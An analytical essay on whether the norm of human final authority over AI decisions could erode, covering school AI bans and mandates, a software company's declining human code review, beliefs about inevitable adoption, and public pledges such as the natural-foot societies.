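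Doctors probably underestimate how many patients would accept this arrangement. If they learned the real figure, hospitals might let AI make more first decisions while doctors kept the power to overrule them. That would increase the use of AI without weakening the norm. The 9% figure does bear on the norm, but neither survey shows whether the other patients were hiding their real views, or how many patients doctors think would accept AI without a doctor.

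### Does anyone hide a preference for AI authority?

In some situations people openly prefer an AI decision. In an online experiment, Chugunova and Luhan (2024, *Ruled by robots*) let participants choose whether a human or an algorithm would decide how to redistribute money among them. More than 60% chose the algorithm. The game was anonymous and the sums were small, so there was probably no norm against this choice and participants had no reason to hide their preference. The result is weak evidence about whether a judge would let an algorithm sentence a defendant.

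Most other research on AI as a decision-maker also relies on direct questions. *What Do People Want From Algorithms?* reports that human supervision and a chance to be heard were important to public support for algorithms in government. In *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel surveyed about 2,500 Americans on handing government decisions to AI. They expected more support when the other party was in power. If people hide their views, direct questions will not reveal them.

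No list experiment seems to have tested whether people would accept AI as the decision-maker. The closest is *Hidden Topics* (2026), which tries the method on language models to see whether it can reveal views the models don't state.

On present evidence, people underreport their use of AI, at least where teachers or colleagues disapprove of it. They may also accept AI authority more than they admit, but no study has shown this. The lack of evidence isn't reassuring, because nobody has looked with a method that could detect hidden acceptance.

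### A study that would settle it

Researchers could start with one group that already faces this question at work, such as radiologists whose hospitals use AI to read scans. The sensitive statement should describe giving up authority to AI, as in the list experiment above, because a statement about using AI would only measure use.

Researchers could randomly divide the radiologists into three groups. The first would answer anonymously, the second would expect their colleagues to see their answers, and the third would take part in a list experiment. Some of the third group would get an extra statement that can't be true of anyone, such as "I have read a scan on the Moon". If the estimate for that statement were 8%, the researchers would know roughly how much of their main result to attribute to carelessness.

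All the radiologists would then guess, for money, how many of their colleagues agreed anonymously. Finally, they would work through old scans whose correct diagnosis is known, earning more for accuracy. Before each batch, they could keep the right to overrule the AI or give it up to finish sooner. Researchers would log those choices to see whether people who say they accept AI authority act on it when they have something to gain.

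The table shows what the main results would mean.

| Accept AI authority anonymously | Accept it in front of colleagues | Think their colleagues accept it | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Few | Few | The norm has real support, and people know it |
| Many | Few | Few | People hide their acceptance and don't know that others share it |
| Many | Few | Many | People know each other's views but fear saying so |
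| Few | Few | Many | The norm has real support, but people think it has gone |

The second row is the situation Kuran describes, in which a norm can collapse once people find out what others think. The fourth row is the reverse and could be just as dangerous. If radiologists see AI everywhere and assume that their colleagues would let it decide, they may stop defending a norm that most of them still believe in. If the Chicago and German students did overestimate how much others used AI, they made a similar mistake.

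With 500 radiologists for each version of the list, the study could detect a 20-point gap between what people admit and what they accept. Detecting a five-point gap would take more than 6,000 radiologists for the list experiment alone. The study could therefore miss a small amount of hidden acceptance, which matters because in Kuran's model a few people with the right thresholds can start a collapse.

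## How did schools and employers move from banning generative AI to requiring it?

Nobody knows whether hidden acceptance of AI authority could end the human-authority norm. But schools and employers have already publicly changed course on the related question of whether people may use generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code on request) at all. In January 2023 the largest school system in the United States blocked the chatbot ChatGPT. By the end of 2025 every primary and secondary school in Beijing had to teach AI, and some employers had made using it part of the job.

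New York, which introduced the best-known ban, never went on to require students to use AI, and in 2026 it banned generative AI again for most of them. Its history therefore doesn't fit the account of a norm tipping from banning AI to requiring it.

### A ban that lasted four months

New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT within two months of its release, citing harm to learning and doubts about safety and accuracy. Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* reports that the block covered only the department's own devices and networks, so students could still use ChatGPT on a phone or at home. Schools could also request access to study the technology.

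Most large districts didn't go even this far, at least among the nine that Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT* covers. That January, New York, Los Angeles and Baltimore County had blocked ChatGPT, while the other six, including Chicago and Philadelphia, had not.

*180 Degree Turn* (Klein, 2023) says that New York's ban spurred other districts to follow. That may be true of some, but Los Angeles had blocked ChatGPT in December, before New York confirmed its own block. Los Angeles described its block as a precaution while it assessed the risks and benefits. The two districts acted within weeks of each other and may both have been reacting to the same new product.

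New York City's school department reversed its restriction on ChatGPT in May 2023. The schools chancellor, David Banks, wrote in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* that a "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what generative AI could do for students, who would work in a world where they needed to understand it. Officials had talked to technology companies and the city's teachers, and learned that some teachers were already using it. Teachers at one middle school in Queens were trying it out for lesson plans and grading papers. Banks also played down the original decision, noting that the department restricted YouTube, Netflix and Roblox in the same way.

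In October the city announced a laboratory to develop its AI policy. By then the "rush to ban AI" of the previous winter had passed, according to Keith Krueger, who leads an association of school technology officials. He told Education Week (2023) that many district leaders now understood that AI was probably in almost every product they bought.

### Who introduced the requirements?

In June 2025 Ohio State University announced that all its undergraduates, starting with the class of 2029, would learn to apply AI in their own field. According to the university's *AI Fluency*, they learn the basics of generative AI in a required introductory seminar and can take a further optional course. By January 2026 the university's colleges had drawn up plans for fitting AI into their degrees, which its *Ohio State’s colleges advance AI Fluency roadmaps for undergraduates* (2026) describes.

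Beijing's policy covers far more people but requires less of each. Schools must teach at least eight class hours of AI a year, either separately or within other subjects, according to Xinhua's *Beijing to introduce AI courses across primary, secondary schools* (2025). Yang (2025), in *Beijing semester kicks off with a scientific focus*, reports about 1.83 million students in more than 1,400 schools. Over a 40-week school year, eight hours averages 12 minutes a week. A school could meet the requirement without allowing students to use chatbots for homework.

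The US executive order of April 2025 on AI education set up a White House task force and told federal agencies to organise a national AI challenge for students and teachers, form partnerships with companies and draw on existing funds, according to Holland & Knight's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (2025). The order didn't require schools to do anything, but it made AI education an official aim, which may have changed what school leaders thought others expected of them.

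The move from banning generative AI to requiring it combines decisions by different organisations about different things. New York restricted a website and then allowed it, while Beijing added a subject to the curriculum. A district could consistently require students to learn how chatbots work and ban them from using chatbots to write essays.

### The restrictions return

On 2 September 2026 New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. The NYC Mayor's Office (2026) says it affects nearly 600,000 children, about two thirds of the city's public school students. Older students will get two 45-minute lessons a year on AI and its risks. ConsumerAffairs' *New York City is putting the brakes on AI* adds that a small number of high school classes, with at most 50,000 students in total, will try five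 approved programs.

The pause followed pressure from parents. The city had published AI guidance for teachers in March, but in June it delayed further guidance after a backlash. More than half of the City Council's members signed a letter against expanding AI in classrooms, according to Engadget's *NYC bans the use of generative AI tools in public schools*. Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?*, credits parents' organising with forcing the pause. Mamdani rejected the technology industry's claim that AI in early education is inevitable. He also said that, apart from research paid for by companies that stood to profit, he had yet to see a study showing that it benefits younger students.

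On the same day, members of the Los Angeles school board learned that their district had already stopped students of all ages from using generative AI on its devices. So did parents who had come to the meeting to demand a moratorium. The Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD adopts moratorium on student AI use* (2026) reports that senior administrators had imposed it on their own authority, in the spirit of the board's June vote to limit screen time. At least one board member had assumed that the previous year's policy still applied. La Nación's *Los Ángeles prohíbe el uso de la IA en las escuelas* reports that this earlier policy let students aged 13 and over use some AI tools after lessons on digital responsibility.

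Parents in both cities had been campaigning against screens and AI in schools, and their campaigns seem to explain the two same-day announcements better than a cascade does. Los Angeles can't have been following New York's announcement, and New York is unlikely to have been following a rule that even board members in Los Angeles didn't know about. Now that both announcements are public, they could still influence other districts. LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) reports that education experts and students in Los Angeles had mixed reactions.

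### An order to double output

In 2023, Samsung, Apple and several large banks limited employees' use of chatbots, largely because they feared staff would paste confidential material into them. In 2025, however, the leaders of Shopify, Duolingo and parts of Microsoft pushed their employees to use AI. Shopify called using AI effectively "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who hadn't started using the tools.

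An employee who could lose her job for not using AI has a reason to use it even if none of her colleagues do. The change then doesn't need a cascade among employees, because it hardly matters how many colleagues each would otherwise wait for. We have unusually good records of how quickly employees complied at one company.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in a June 2025 email to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by approved code changes per engineer. The researchers had logs of who used AI tools and when, and records of about 196,000 code changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

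The company reached its goal, but it took ten months. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To see where the increase came from, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they first used an AI tool, and allowed for changes among other developers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, until it had roughly doubled after nine months. The general shift in output after the order was only about 10%, and it disappeared once the researchers accounted for accumulated AI use.

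The order may still have had an effect, since most developers started using Claude Code, one of the two tools the researchers tracked, in the months after it. But the company introduced Claude Code at about the same time, so we can't tell how many would have started using it without the order. About a fifth of the developers in the main sample never used either tool, although some may have left the company early in the study.

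Developers don't seem to have met the target just by splitting the same work into smaller changes, since the median change grew from 35 lines to 61 and changes of ten lines or fewer became less common. Still, He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case, because it was enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit what developers spent on it. The exact size of the gain is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start and some of the researchers' other methods gave smaller estimates.

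### Was the change abrupt?

Each of these decisions changed a rule from one day to the next, but we can't infer from this that schools or employers in general changed abruptly. To find out, we would need to ask the same organisations the same question at several dates.

The available counts are much weaker than that. Three of nine large districts had blocked ChatGPT in January 2023. The Korea Times' *AI banned for elementary, middle school students in NYC* (2026) reports that at least 37 US states now have official guidance on AI in schools. These figures don't form a trend, because one counts bans and the other counts guidance, which might encourage AI, restrict it, or do both. He and colleagues cite surveys of software developers which found that 90% used AI in 2025 and over 70% used it daily in 2026. The surveys measure use, which can become common before an employer permits it or long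 after.

At the one company with monthly records, output climbed over ten months. Over roughly the same period, the share of code changes that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%, and it rose fastest after the release of a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. That is quick for a workforce of several hundred engineers, but the change did not happen within days of an order.

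Even if we had a good series for schools and it showed the familiar S-shaped curve, that wouldn't prove that districts had followed one another. Suppose 100 districts ignore one another, and each allows a chatbot once its quality reaches a level the district finds acceptable. These levels follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, and the quality of the best chatbot starts at 20 and rises by ten points every three months. The number of districts that allow it then follows an S-shaped curve, going from 2 to 9, 25, 50, 75, 91 and 98.

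### What drove the reversals?

The table lists five explanations and what we would expect to find if each were a major cause.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Organisations followed their peers | A district changes its rule soon after districts it watches do, even if nothing else has changed |
| Leaders decided | Rules change when leaders do, and differ between otherwise similar organisations |
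| Products became better or safer | Rules change when a suitable product arrives, whatever peers are doing |
| Nobody could enforce the bans | AI use is about as common under a ban as without one |
| Competition | Organisations with strong rivals change first |

Top-down decisions fit the known dates best. Chancellor Banks reversed New York's first ban, a new mayor announced the second, administrators in Los Angeles acted without a board vote, and a technology officer set the software company's target. But this doesn't explain why they made those decisions. Banks knew that other districts would look to New York for guidance, and he may well have been watching them too.

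The role of leaders does change the size of the group whose thresholds matter. If a few hundred school superintendents decide, rather than millions of students, a single appointment can change the rules for a whole city. Chance then matters more, as it did in Granovetter's crowds of 100.

Better products are a weak explanation for the change in New York, where the first ban ended after about four months. Banks said that officials had learned more about generative AI, but he didn't say that ChatGPT had become safer. The explanation partly fits Los Angeles, where teachers use Gemini and Copilot, chatbots from Google and Microsoft, under licences that the district manages. It is more plausible for companies, but He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of better models from the general growth in AI use at the company they studied. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025,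 a month with no new model, they found as large an effect as for the real releases.

Some districts are bringing back AI bans, which suggests that difficulty of enforcement was not the main reason for dropping them. Bans are hard to enforce outside school, especially when students hide their use of AI, but schools can restrict it on their own devices. New York is disabling the AI features of 38 programs, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026), and Los Angeles has blocked chatbots but left the automatic summaries in search results. A school or university that only needs to know what students can do unaided can hold a handwritten exam, which is much easier to police than a rule about homework.

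Competition may explain why restrictions have returned in schools while the software company kept moving towards more AI. A public school district has few direct rivals, whereas a software company may lose customers to a faster one. Another possible explanation is that AI defeats the purpose of some schoolwork. A company that gets working code from an AI tool has what it wanted, but a school assigns an essay to make the student think, which doesn't happen if AI writes it. Schools might therefore have gone back to restrictions even if they had competed as hard as software companies.

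Peer influence has the least direct support, although it is the explanation closest to the threshold models. The main evidence for it is Klein's report that New York spurred other districts, and the early block in Los Angeles doesn't fit. We could test it by looking for districts that changed their rule for a local reason. For example, a new superintendent might lift a ban because he likes AI, which wouldn't change the products available to other districts. If neighbouring districts then lift their bans sooner than similar districts far away, they are probably following the first district. The same comparison would work for a bank whose new chief executive reverses its policy.

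To test the other explanations, researchers would need to know when many organisations changed their rules, bought AI products and replaced their leaders. They would also need to measure AI use under a ban without exposing students to blame. New York can't provide these measurements yet, as city officials have admitted that they have little hard data on how much AI its schools use.

### Using AI and letting it decide

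Almost all of these rules concern permission to use AI. New York unblocked ChatGPT and Ohio State told students to learn to use it, but neither gave an AI system the final say over anything. A student who hands in a chatbot-written essay is still responsible for it, as is an engineer who submits AI-written code.

The main exception in the school policies limits AI's authority. Gould (2026), in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, reports that New York's new rules forbid teachers to use AI for grading, managing crises and some decisions about students, although they may still use it to plan lessons. In 2023 Banks had mentioned grading papers as one of the promising uses teachers were trying. As AI use became ordinary over the next three years, the city grew stricter about using AI in decisions that affect a student's record. Los Angeles, by contrast, lets teachers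 use AI for grading, presumably with the teacher free to change the grade.

The early bans are also a poor guide to how an established norm would weaken. Organisations began to drop them after a few weeks or months. Hardly anyone had grown used to them or learned whether colleagues obeyed them, and people could easily break them at home. Patients, courts and other doctors have had far longer to come to expect that a doctor will have the final say over a diagnosis.

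Code review by colleagues did weaken in this period. Long before AI tools, software companies commonly had a colleague check each change to the code before it took effect. At the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers couldn't keep up when output doubled. The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times.

| Share of code changes | Before the order | By April 2026 |
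|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | About 19% | About 84% |

People reviewed more changes than before, looking at roughly 2.4 times as many and commenting on about two thirds more. But the total number of changes grew to 3.1 times what it had been. The number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, and their share of the total rose from 11% to 32%. Late in the study, the company also began to let some changes through on an AI system's approval.

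This bears more directly on the human-authority norm than anything in the school policies. Engineers kept the power to overrule the AI, since they could still undo a change afterwards, but a growing share of the code went in without anyone reviewing it first. There were no obvious problems, and the share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, although He and colleagues warn that this measure is crude and could miss defects that surface later. They recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of human review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes may go through without review.

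## Does the belief that AI adoption is inevitable weaken the norm?

Anyone with the software company's records could count the code changes that no person had reviewed. Hospital managers and judges rarely have such records about their peers, so they must guess how far others have gone in letting AI decide. A wrong guess can matter as much as a real change, because people respond to the share of their peers they believe has switched. A group with a tipping point of 30% and true adoption of 20% will tip if everyone believes adoption is 40%.

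### When a wrong belief comes true

If 20% of a group has adopted AI but people believe 40% have, everyone with a threshold of 40% or less switches in the next round. Because 40% is above the tipping point, these people make up more than 40% of the group, so adoption rises past the mistaken estimate. Had people known the true share, adoption would have fallen from 20%.

In the drift example, thresholds at first averaged 40% and hardly anyone had switched. If everyone overestimated the share of switchers by 11 percentage points, the old behaviour would collapse, because the mistake has the same effect as lowering every threshold by 11 points. The collapse would start slowly, with the true share staying below 20% for more than 40 rounds. Correcting the mistake in that time would still stop the change, because the tipping point with accurate beliefs is 34%.

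A claim of inevitability is about the future, so it can influence even people who know how many have delegated so far. Suppose a hospital would gain 2 by delegating, faces a sanction of 5 and feels pressure of 3 from hospitals that have delegated. Its tipping point is 37.5%. If only 10% of hospitals have delegated and it can decide again every month, it does not delegate. But if delegating requires a five-year contract, the hospital has to consider the share over the whole five years. If it expects that share to rise steadily to 80%, it signs, because the average it expects is 45%, which is above its tipping point.

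The same belief can weaken sanctions. A doctor who thinks AI will soon decide everything may see little point in objecting when a colleague lets it decide today. If this lowers the sanction from 5 to 3, the tipping point falls from 37.5% to about 17%.

### Does news of a trend change what people do?

The best-known experiments on perceived trends concern meat. *Dynamic Norms Promote Sustainable Behavior, Even if It Is Counternormative* (Sparkman and Walton, 2017) reports experiments in which some Americans read that people were starting to eat less meat, although most still ate a lot. Reading this made them more interested in cutting down, and in a café the message doubled orders of meatless meals. One reason seems to have been that people expected less meat eating in the future and adjusted early, which Sparkman and Walton call preconformity. Sparkman told Stanford News (2017) that people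 overturn a status quo perhaps more often than we notice, as they did with seat belts.

The result hasn't replicated well. *Dynamic Norms and Food Choice* (2021), a University of Sussex study, repeated the test with 846 British adults. One group read that 30% of people in the UK make an effort to limit their meat consumption, another read that 30% had started to do so in the last five years, and a third read nothing. The message about change didn't affect people's interest in eating less meat, their attitudes or their intentions. It also didn't affect how much meat they expected others to eat in future, so the study didn't test what happens when people come to expect a change.

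A set of online experiments by Weikertová and colleagues comes closer to doing that. According to Regression to the Meat's *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions*, a researcher's review of such trials, participants came to believe that more people were giving up meat but were no keener on a meatless diet themselves. In four restaurant field experiments by Sparkman and colleagues, also covered in the review, vegetarian sales rose by 1 to 2.5 percentage points in three, not always significantly, and fell by 3.7 points in the fourth. Some messages may have failed because people didn't take them in. When researchers interviewed 155 customers of workplace cafeterias that had displayed a message for weeks, only three could recall it correctly.

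*No short-term benefit of a dynamic norm intervention* likewise reports moderate evidence that trend messages had no net effect on meat eating over seven days, although they worked better with visual cues. *Unpacking Dynamic Norms* (Reintgen Kamphuisen, Bouman and van der Werff, 2026), the largest summary, pooled 79 studies of environmental behaviour and found correlations between 0.03 and 0.10. At the top of that range, the message accounts for about 1% of the variation in what people do. Messages worked better when they covered what people approve of as well as what they do, which fits Bicchieri's view that social norms rest on expectations about both.

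Norm messages in general may be less effective than their reputation suggests. Papakonstantinou (2025) reviewed their use in public health and concluded that they don't improve behaviour after adjusting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. But few of the studies checked whether the messages changed what people believed about others.

Given these results, a few claims about an unstoppable trend would probably not change much by themselves. But diners lose nothing by ordering a different meal from the people around them. In the blue and green game, where players lost money by choosing differently from others, a single poll was usually enough to bring about change. A hospital is probably somewhere in between, since it can keep treating patients its own way but competes with other hospitals for money and staff. Hearing the same prediction from suppliers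 and colleagues for years could also be far more persuasive than seeing a cafeteria poster.

### A product its users would rather nobody had

People can also be stuck with a product even when they judge each other correctly. For example, a student's well-being might be 0 in a world without Instagram, −1 if everyone uses it, including her, and −6 if she alone quits, because she would miss news and invitations. She would pay up to 5 to keep her account, so a standard measure of consumer benefit would value Instagram at 5 for her, even though she would pay up to 1 for nobody to have it.

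Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied TikTok and Instagram in experiments that gave college students a financial reason to answer truthfully. Students benefited from both platforms on the standard measure, but the benefit turned into a loss once the researchers counted the harm that the platforms do to people who don't use them. They call this a product market trap, in which active users would prefer the product not to exist. An earlier version of the paper (2023) gives luxury brands as another possible case, because people without them may lose status.

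We can't tell such a trap from an ordinary success by counting how many people adopt something. In the formula for delegation, the pressure k could come from the benefit to a hospital of joining those that have delegated, or from the harm it suffers by staying out. The tipping point is the same, but in the second case every hospital may end up worse off. Correcting people's beliefs about each other wouldn't free them from the trap, because the student already knows how many of her friends use Instagram. She would need to leave together with them, and she is unlikely to suggest it if she thinks Instagram is here to stay.

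AI may work like this for part of the public. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 Elon University poll in which 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week. But 69% thought AI would weaken bonds between people, and 64% thought it would undermine our sense of purpose by replacing people in most tasks. Among users, 39% said they were becoming too dependent on it for answers. Still, most people also described benefits, such as learning new things, and someone can worry about where a technology is going and still want it to exist. To show that AI is a trap, researchers would have to find that its users would prefer a world without it.

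### How many people use AI, and how many do others think use it?

We need to know how widespread AI adoption is before asking whether people overestimate it, and estimates depend heavily on the survey question. WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026) gives three figures from one Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees. SurveyMonkey (2026) asked workers about daily use half a year later, and Pew Research Center (2026) asked all adults about chatbots.

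| What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year (Gallup) | 50% |
| Employees who use it at least a few times a week (Gallup) | 28% |
| Employees who use it daily (Gallup) | 13% |
| Workers who use it daily (SurveyMonkey) | About 30% |
| Firms that use AI (US Census Bureau, July 2026) | 22% |
| Adults who ever use chatbots (Pew Research Center) | About half |
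| Adults who used a large language model in the past week (Rainie and Anderson) | 65% |

Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. The share of people who had used a language model in the past week in one survey was higher than the share who ever use a chatbot in another. The gap in daily use, 13% against 30%, could reflect fast growth between February and August, or differences in samples or wording. Someone who believes that half of all workers use AI is right if she means occasional use, but badly wrong if she means daily use.

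Direct comparisons of what people believe others do with what others actually do mostly involve students. Students in Chicago, for example, estimated that their peers used AI much more than they did themselves. KQED's *Is Everyone Using AI* warns that students who believe nearly everyone relies on AI may use it just to keep up, and compares this with drinking. More than 25 years ago, American colleges began to worry that warnings about binge drinking encouraged it, and many of them publicised figures showing that most students drank moderately. Some public health officials say heavy drinking then declined, but Papakonstantinou's review is a reason to be cautious about attributing the decline to those figures.

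Surveys about pressure to use AI are indirect evidence of what workers believe about each other. Verasight's *Nearly eight in ten feel no pressure to use AI at work*, a survey of 971 US adults in the summer of 2025, found that 22% felt pressure to use AI to keep up with others in their field. The Johns Hopkins researchers found that nearly half of working adults aged 18 to 29 feel pressure to use AI. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second covers only young workers, and some of their pressure may come from employers who require AI. Colleagues can apply pressure too. SurveyMonkey found that one in four workers who use AI had told a colleague to ask AI before coming to them.

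For the human-authority norm, it would be most useful to measure what managers believe comparable organisations have done. Researchers could ask hospital managers to estimate how many of 100 similar hospitals let an AI system's decision take effect with no doctor able to overrule it, then compare the estimates with an actual count.

An Australian trial has a similar design but concerns students and ordinary AI use. In *Gaps in Generative AI Adoption*, Incekara-Hafalir and Li (2025) planned to ask 200 students how much they used generative AI and what they thought their peers and employers felt about it. Half of another 300 students would then learn how employers value AI skills. The researchers would measure whether this changed what students would pay for an AI course, how much they planned to use AI, and whether they found its undisclosed use in their studies morally acceptable. The trial's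 registry entry, last updated in November 2025, contains no results.

The last of those measures combines a direct question with a list experiment, so it could show whether news about employers changes what students privately accept or only what they admit. But the trial is probably too small to show this. Each version of the list would go to only 75 students in each half of the sample. If their totals vary as much as in the earlier example with doctors, each estimate of hidden acceptance will have a margin of error of about 32 percentage points.

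### "Deal with it"

Some claims of inevitability have little evidence behind them. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026) reported the Gallup survey under the line "There's no stopping the growth of AI in the workforce," but the half in the headline includes people who use AI a few times a year.

Other claims that AI adoption is inevitable come from people with authority over their audience, or at least a public platform. Brookings' *Policy, not PR, will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* describes three speakers at American graduation ceremonies. A real estate executive called the rise of AI the next industrial revolution, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt praised a world dominated by AI, and the head of a record label told students to "deal with it". Students booed or heckled all three. Mayor Mamdani rejected the idea of inevitability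 when he announced New York's moratorium.

Critics of AI can also spread the belief that its adoption is inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues wrote their argument about competition as a warning, but a manager who accepts it has a new reason to expect rivals to delegate to AI. People who predict mass unemployment also describe AI as unstoppable. According to Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026), 73% of US adults under 30 expect AI to take away jobs over the next two decades, up from 61% in 2024. Axios suggests that such dire predictions are adding to hostility to AI.

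That hostility is growing among the people who use AI most readily. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that 55% of US adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, compared with 31% in 2021. Gizmodo's *Gen Z's Use of AI Is Plateauing as Youth Feel Less Hopeful* describes a Gallup poll of more than 1,500 people aged 14 to 29 in which AI use had not risen since the year before. These findings don't prove that claims of inevitability caused the resistance, since young people may be worried about jobs, but they are evidence against the idea that people who expect AI to spread will necessarily go along with it. In the Elon University poll, 18% of Americans said AI already heavily influences their daily routine and another 45% expected it to within five years, yet many of them must also be among the majority who fear its effects.

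Some people hold back from using AI for reasons that have little to do with what others do. Fortune's *Why are workers resisting AI* (2026) reports that among employees who have AI tools at work but don't use them, about a quarter had tried AI at work and didn't find it helpful, and about a fifth didn't feel ready to use it well. One contract administrator uses AI for mundane tasks but still makes her own PowerPoint slides because it took her time to learn how. She might keep making them herself even if she heard that everyone else had switched to AI.

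### What if the forecasts are right?

A prediction that most people will use AI may be accurate. Pew Research Center found that the share of US adults who use chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half in 2026. A hospital may be right to expect its rivals to buy AI systems and to plan for it.

Such forecasts can come true whether or not they influence anyone. If AI improves until most hospitals would gain by delegating to it whatever other hospitals did, they will delegate even if nobody has predicted it. But hospitals may also delegate only because each expects the others to, and a forecast may have contributed to that expectation. To find out whether forecasts have an effect of their own, we would have to compare places with the same technology but different expectations.

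People can also believe that everyone will use AI and still expect a human to have the final say. SurveyMonkey found that 35% of workers would bar junior staff from using AI at all, at a time when three in ten workers used it every day.

People may confuse using AI with letting it decide. Suppose that 60 of the 80 hospitals in a region use AI and four of them let it decide. A manager who hears that 75% of hospitals "have adopted AI" may conclude that 75% have given up their doctors' final say, when only 5% have. If her tipping point is 37.5%, she would then give up her own doctors' final say because she wrongly believes that most hospitals have done so. A survey that counted the four hospitals separately would prevent this mistake.

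## Can public pledges keep the norm in place?

The manager wrongly believed that most hospitals had given up their doctors' final say. If those hospitals had publicly promised to keep it, the manager might not have made that mistake, because a promise is much easier to observe than a doctor's power to overrule an AI system.

A public pledge shows what the pledger wants, or at least what she is willing to say she wants. If everyone hears it at once, each person also knows that the others have heard it, as with the poll in the blue and green game. The pledger also stands to lose something, such as her reputation, if she breaks her word. And she can make her pledge conditional on others joining, so she never has to act alone.

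In the formula for delegation, let r be what a hospital loses by breaking its pledge. If all the hospitals have pledged, the tipping point rises from (s − g)/(s + k) to (s + r − g)/(s + k). With a sanction s of 5, pressure k of 3 and a private gain g of 4, a loss r of 2 raises the tipping point from 12.5% to 37.5%.

A hospital that promises to keep its doctors in charge whatever other hospitals do has made a unilateral pledge. If it promises to do so only while at least 50 of the region's 80 hospitals do the same, its pledge is conditional. Either pledge is enforceable if somebody can punish a breach, as an insurer could by cancelling the hospital's cover.

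### The natural-foot societies

The classic case of a pledge that helped to end a norm is footbinding in China. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, argues that parents bound their daughters' feet because they thought the girls couldn't otherwise marry well. A family that stopped alone put its daughter's marriage at risk, so even opponents of footbinding practised it. China's Manchu rulers tried and failed to abolish it in 1665 and 1847.

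In 1874 missionaries founded a society for their converts and borrowed the pledge from American campaigners against alcohol. Members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons made the promise about daughters practical, because it meant the girls would have somebody to marry. A Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the rate of footbinding fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919.

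Mackie explains the societies' success with two numbers, the tipping point and the smallest number of families who would be better off if they all gave up footbinding together, even while everyone else carried on. He compares footbinding to a theatre where the whole audience stands, although everyone would see just as well if they all sat. One person who sits down alone sees nothing. If a whole column sits, its members can rest their legs, though their view is poor, and they would like the next column to join them.

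A pledge society can therefore last with far fewer members than the tipping point. Each new member also gives the existing members' children more people to marry. Members can also persuade outsiders that natural feet are better, which lowers the tipping point. Once the tipping point falls below the number who have already pledged, everyone else follows.

General modernisation doesn't explain the change very well. Mackie cites a survey of Chinese cities that found parents still arranged 54% of marriages between 1900 and 1938, by which time footbinding there had largely ended. A missionary reported in 1865 that only poverty kept more families from binding their daughters' feet. But China had a revolution in 1911 and banned footbinding nationally in 1912, so we can't tell how much of the change the pledges caused.

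### Did declarations against genital cutting work?

Mackie predicted that similar pledges would help to end female genital cutting. In 1998 he learned that villages in Senegal, starting with Malicounda, had already come up with the same technique without having heard of his theory. Tostan, a charity active in Senegal, runs education programmes that usually lead to a public declaration against cutting.

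The evaluations are mixed. *What interventions are effective to prevent or respond to female genital mutilation?*, a review of evidence from 2008 to 2020, rates declarations as highly effective when communities get support afterwards. *A realist synthesis of controlled studies to determine the effectiveness of interventions* includes a less encouraging example from Mali, where 132 people in five villages took part in Tostan's programme. More of them opposed cutting afterwards, but only 8% had opposed it at the start, compared with 25% of the comparison group. Because the groups differed from the start, we can't confidently credit the programme with the increase. People who say they oppose cutting in an interview may also still have their own daughters cut.

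People can falsify their preferences in a declaration as easily as in any other public statement. If the whole village is declaring, a family that intends to cut its daughters has good reason to join in. If families cut for reasons unrelated to marriage, as some of the Sudanese evidence suggests, a promise about whom their sons will marry won't remove the main obstacle to stopping.

Some Senegalese communities have made their pledges enforceable. According to *Geographic Variation of Female Genital Mutilation and Legal Enforcement in Sub-Saharan Africa*, village chiefs can fine people who signed up to a plan to abandon genital cutting and then practised it. This gives a family a reason to keep its word even if it signed only to please the neighbours.

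### What changes when the aim is to keep a norm?

Mackie notes that the temptation facing the natural-foot societies disappeared once enough families had joined to be better off together. If human authority over AI is a convention, a pledge to keep it should be similarly easy to honour. If it is a restraint, the temptation lasts and grows as AI improves. In the example above, a penalty of 2 raised the tipping point to 37.5%. If better AI then raises the private gain from 4 to 6, the tipping point falls back to 12.5%, and the penalty would have to double to return it to 37.5%.

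Breaches are also harder to see than they were with footbinding. A bride's family could hardly hide bound feet, but a hospital can break its pledge by letting an AI make decisions that doctors merely sign. A useful pledge therefore has to promise more than human sign-off.

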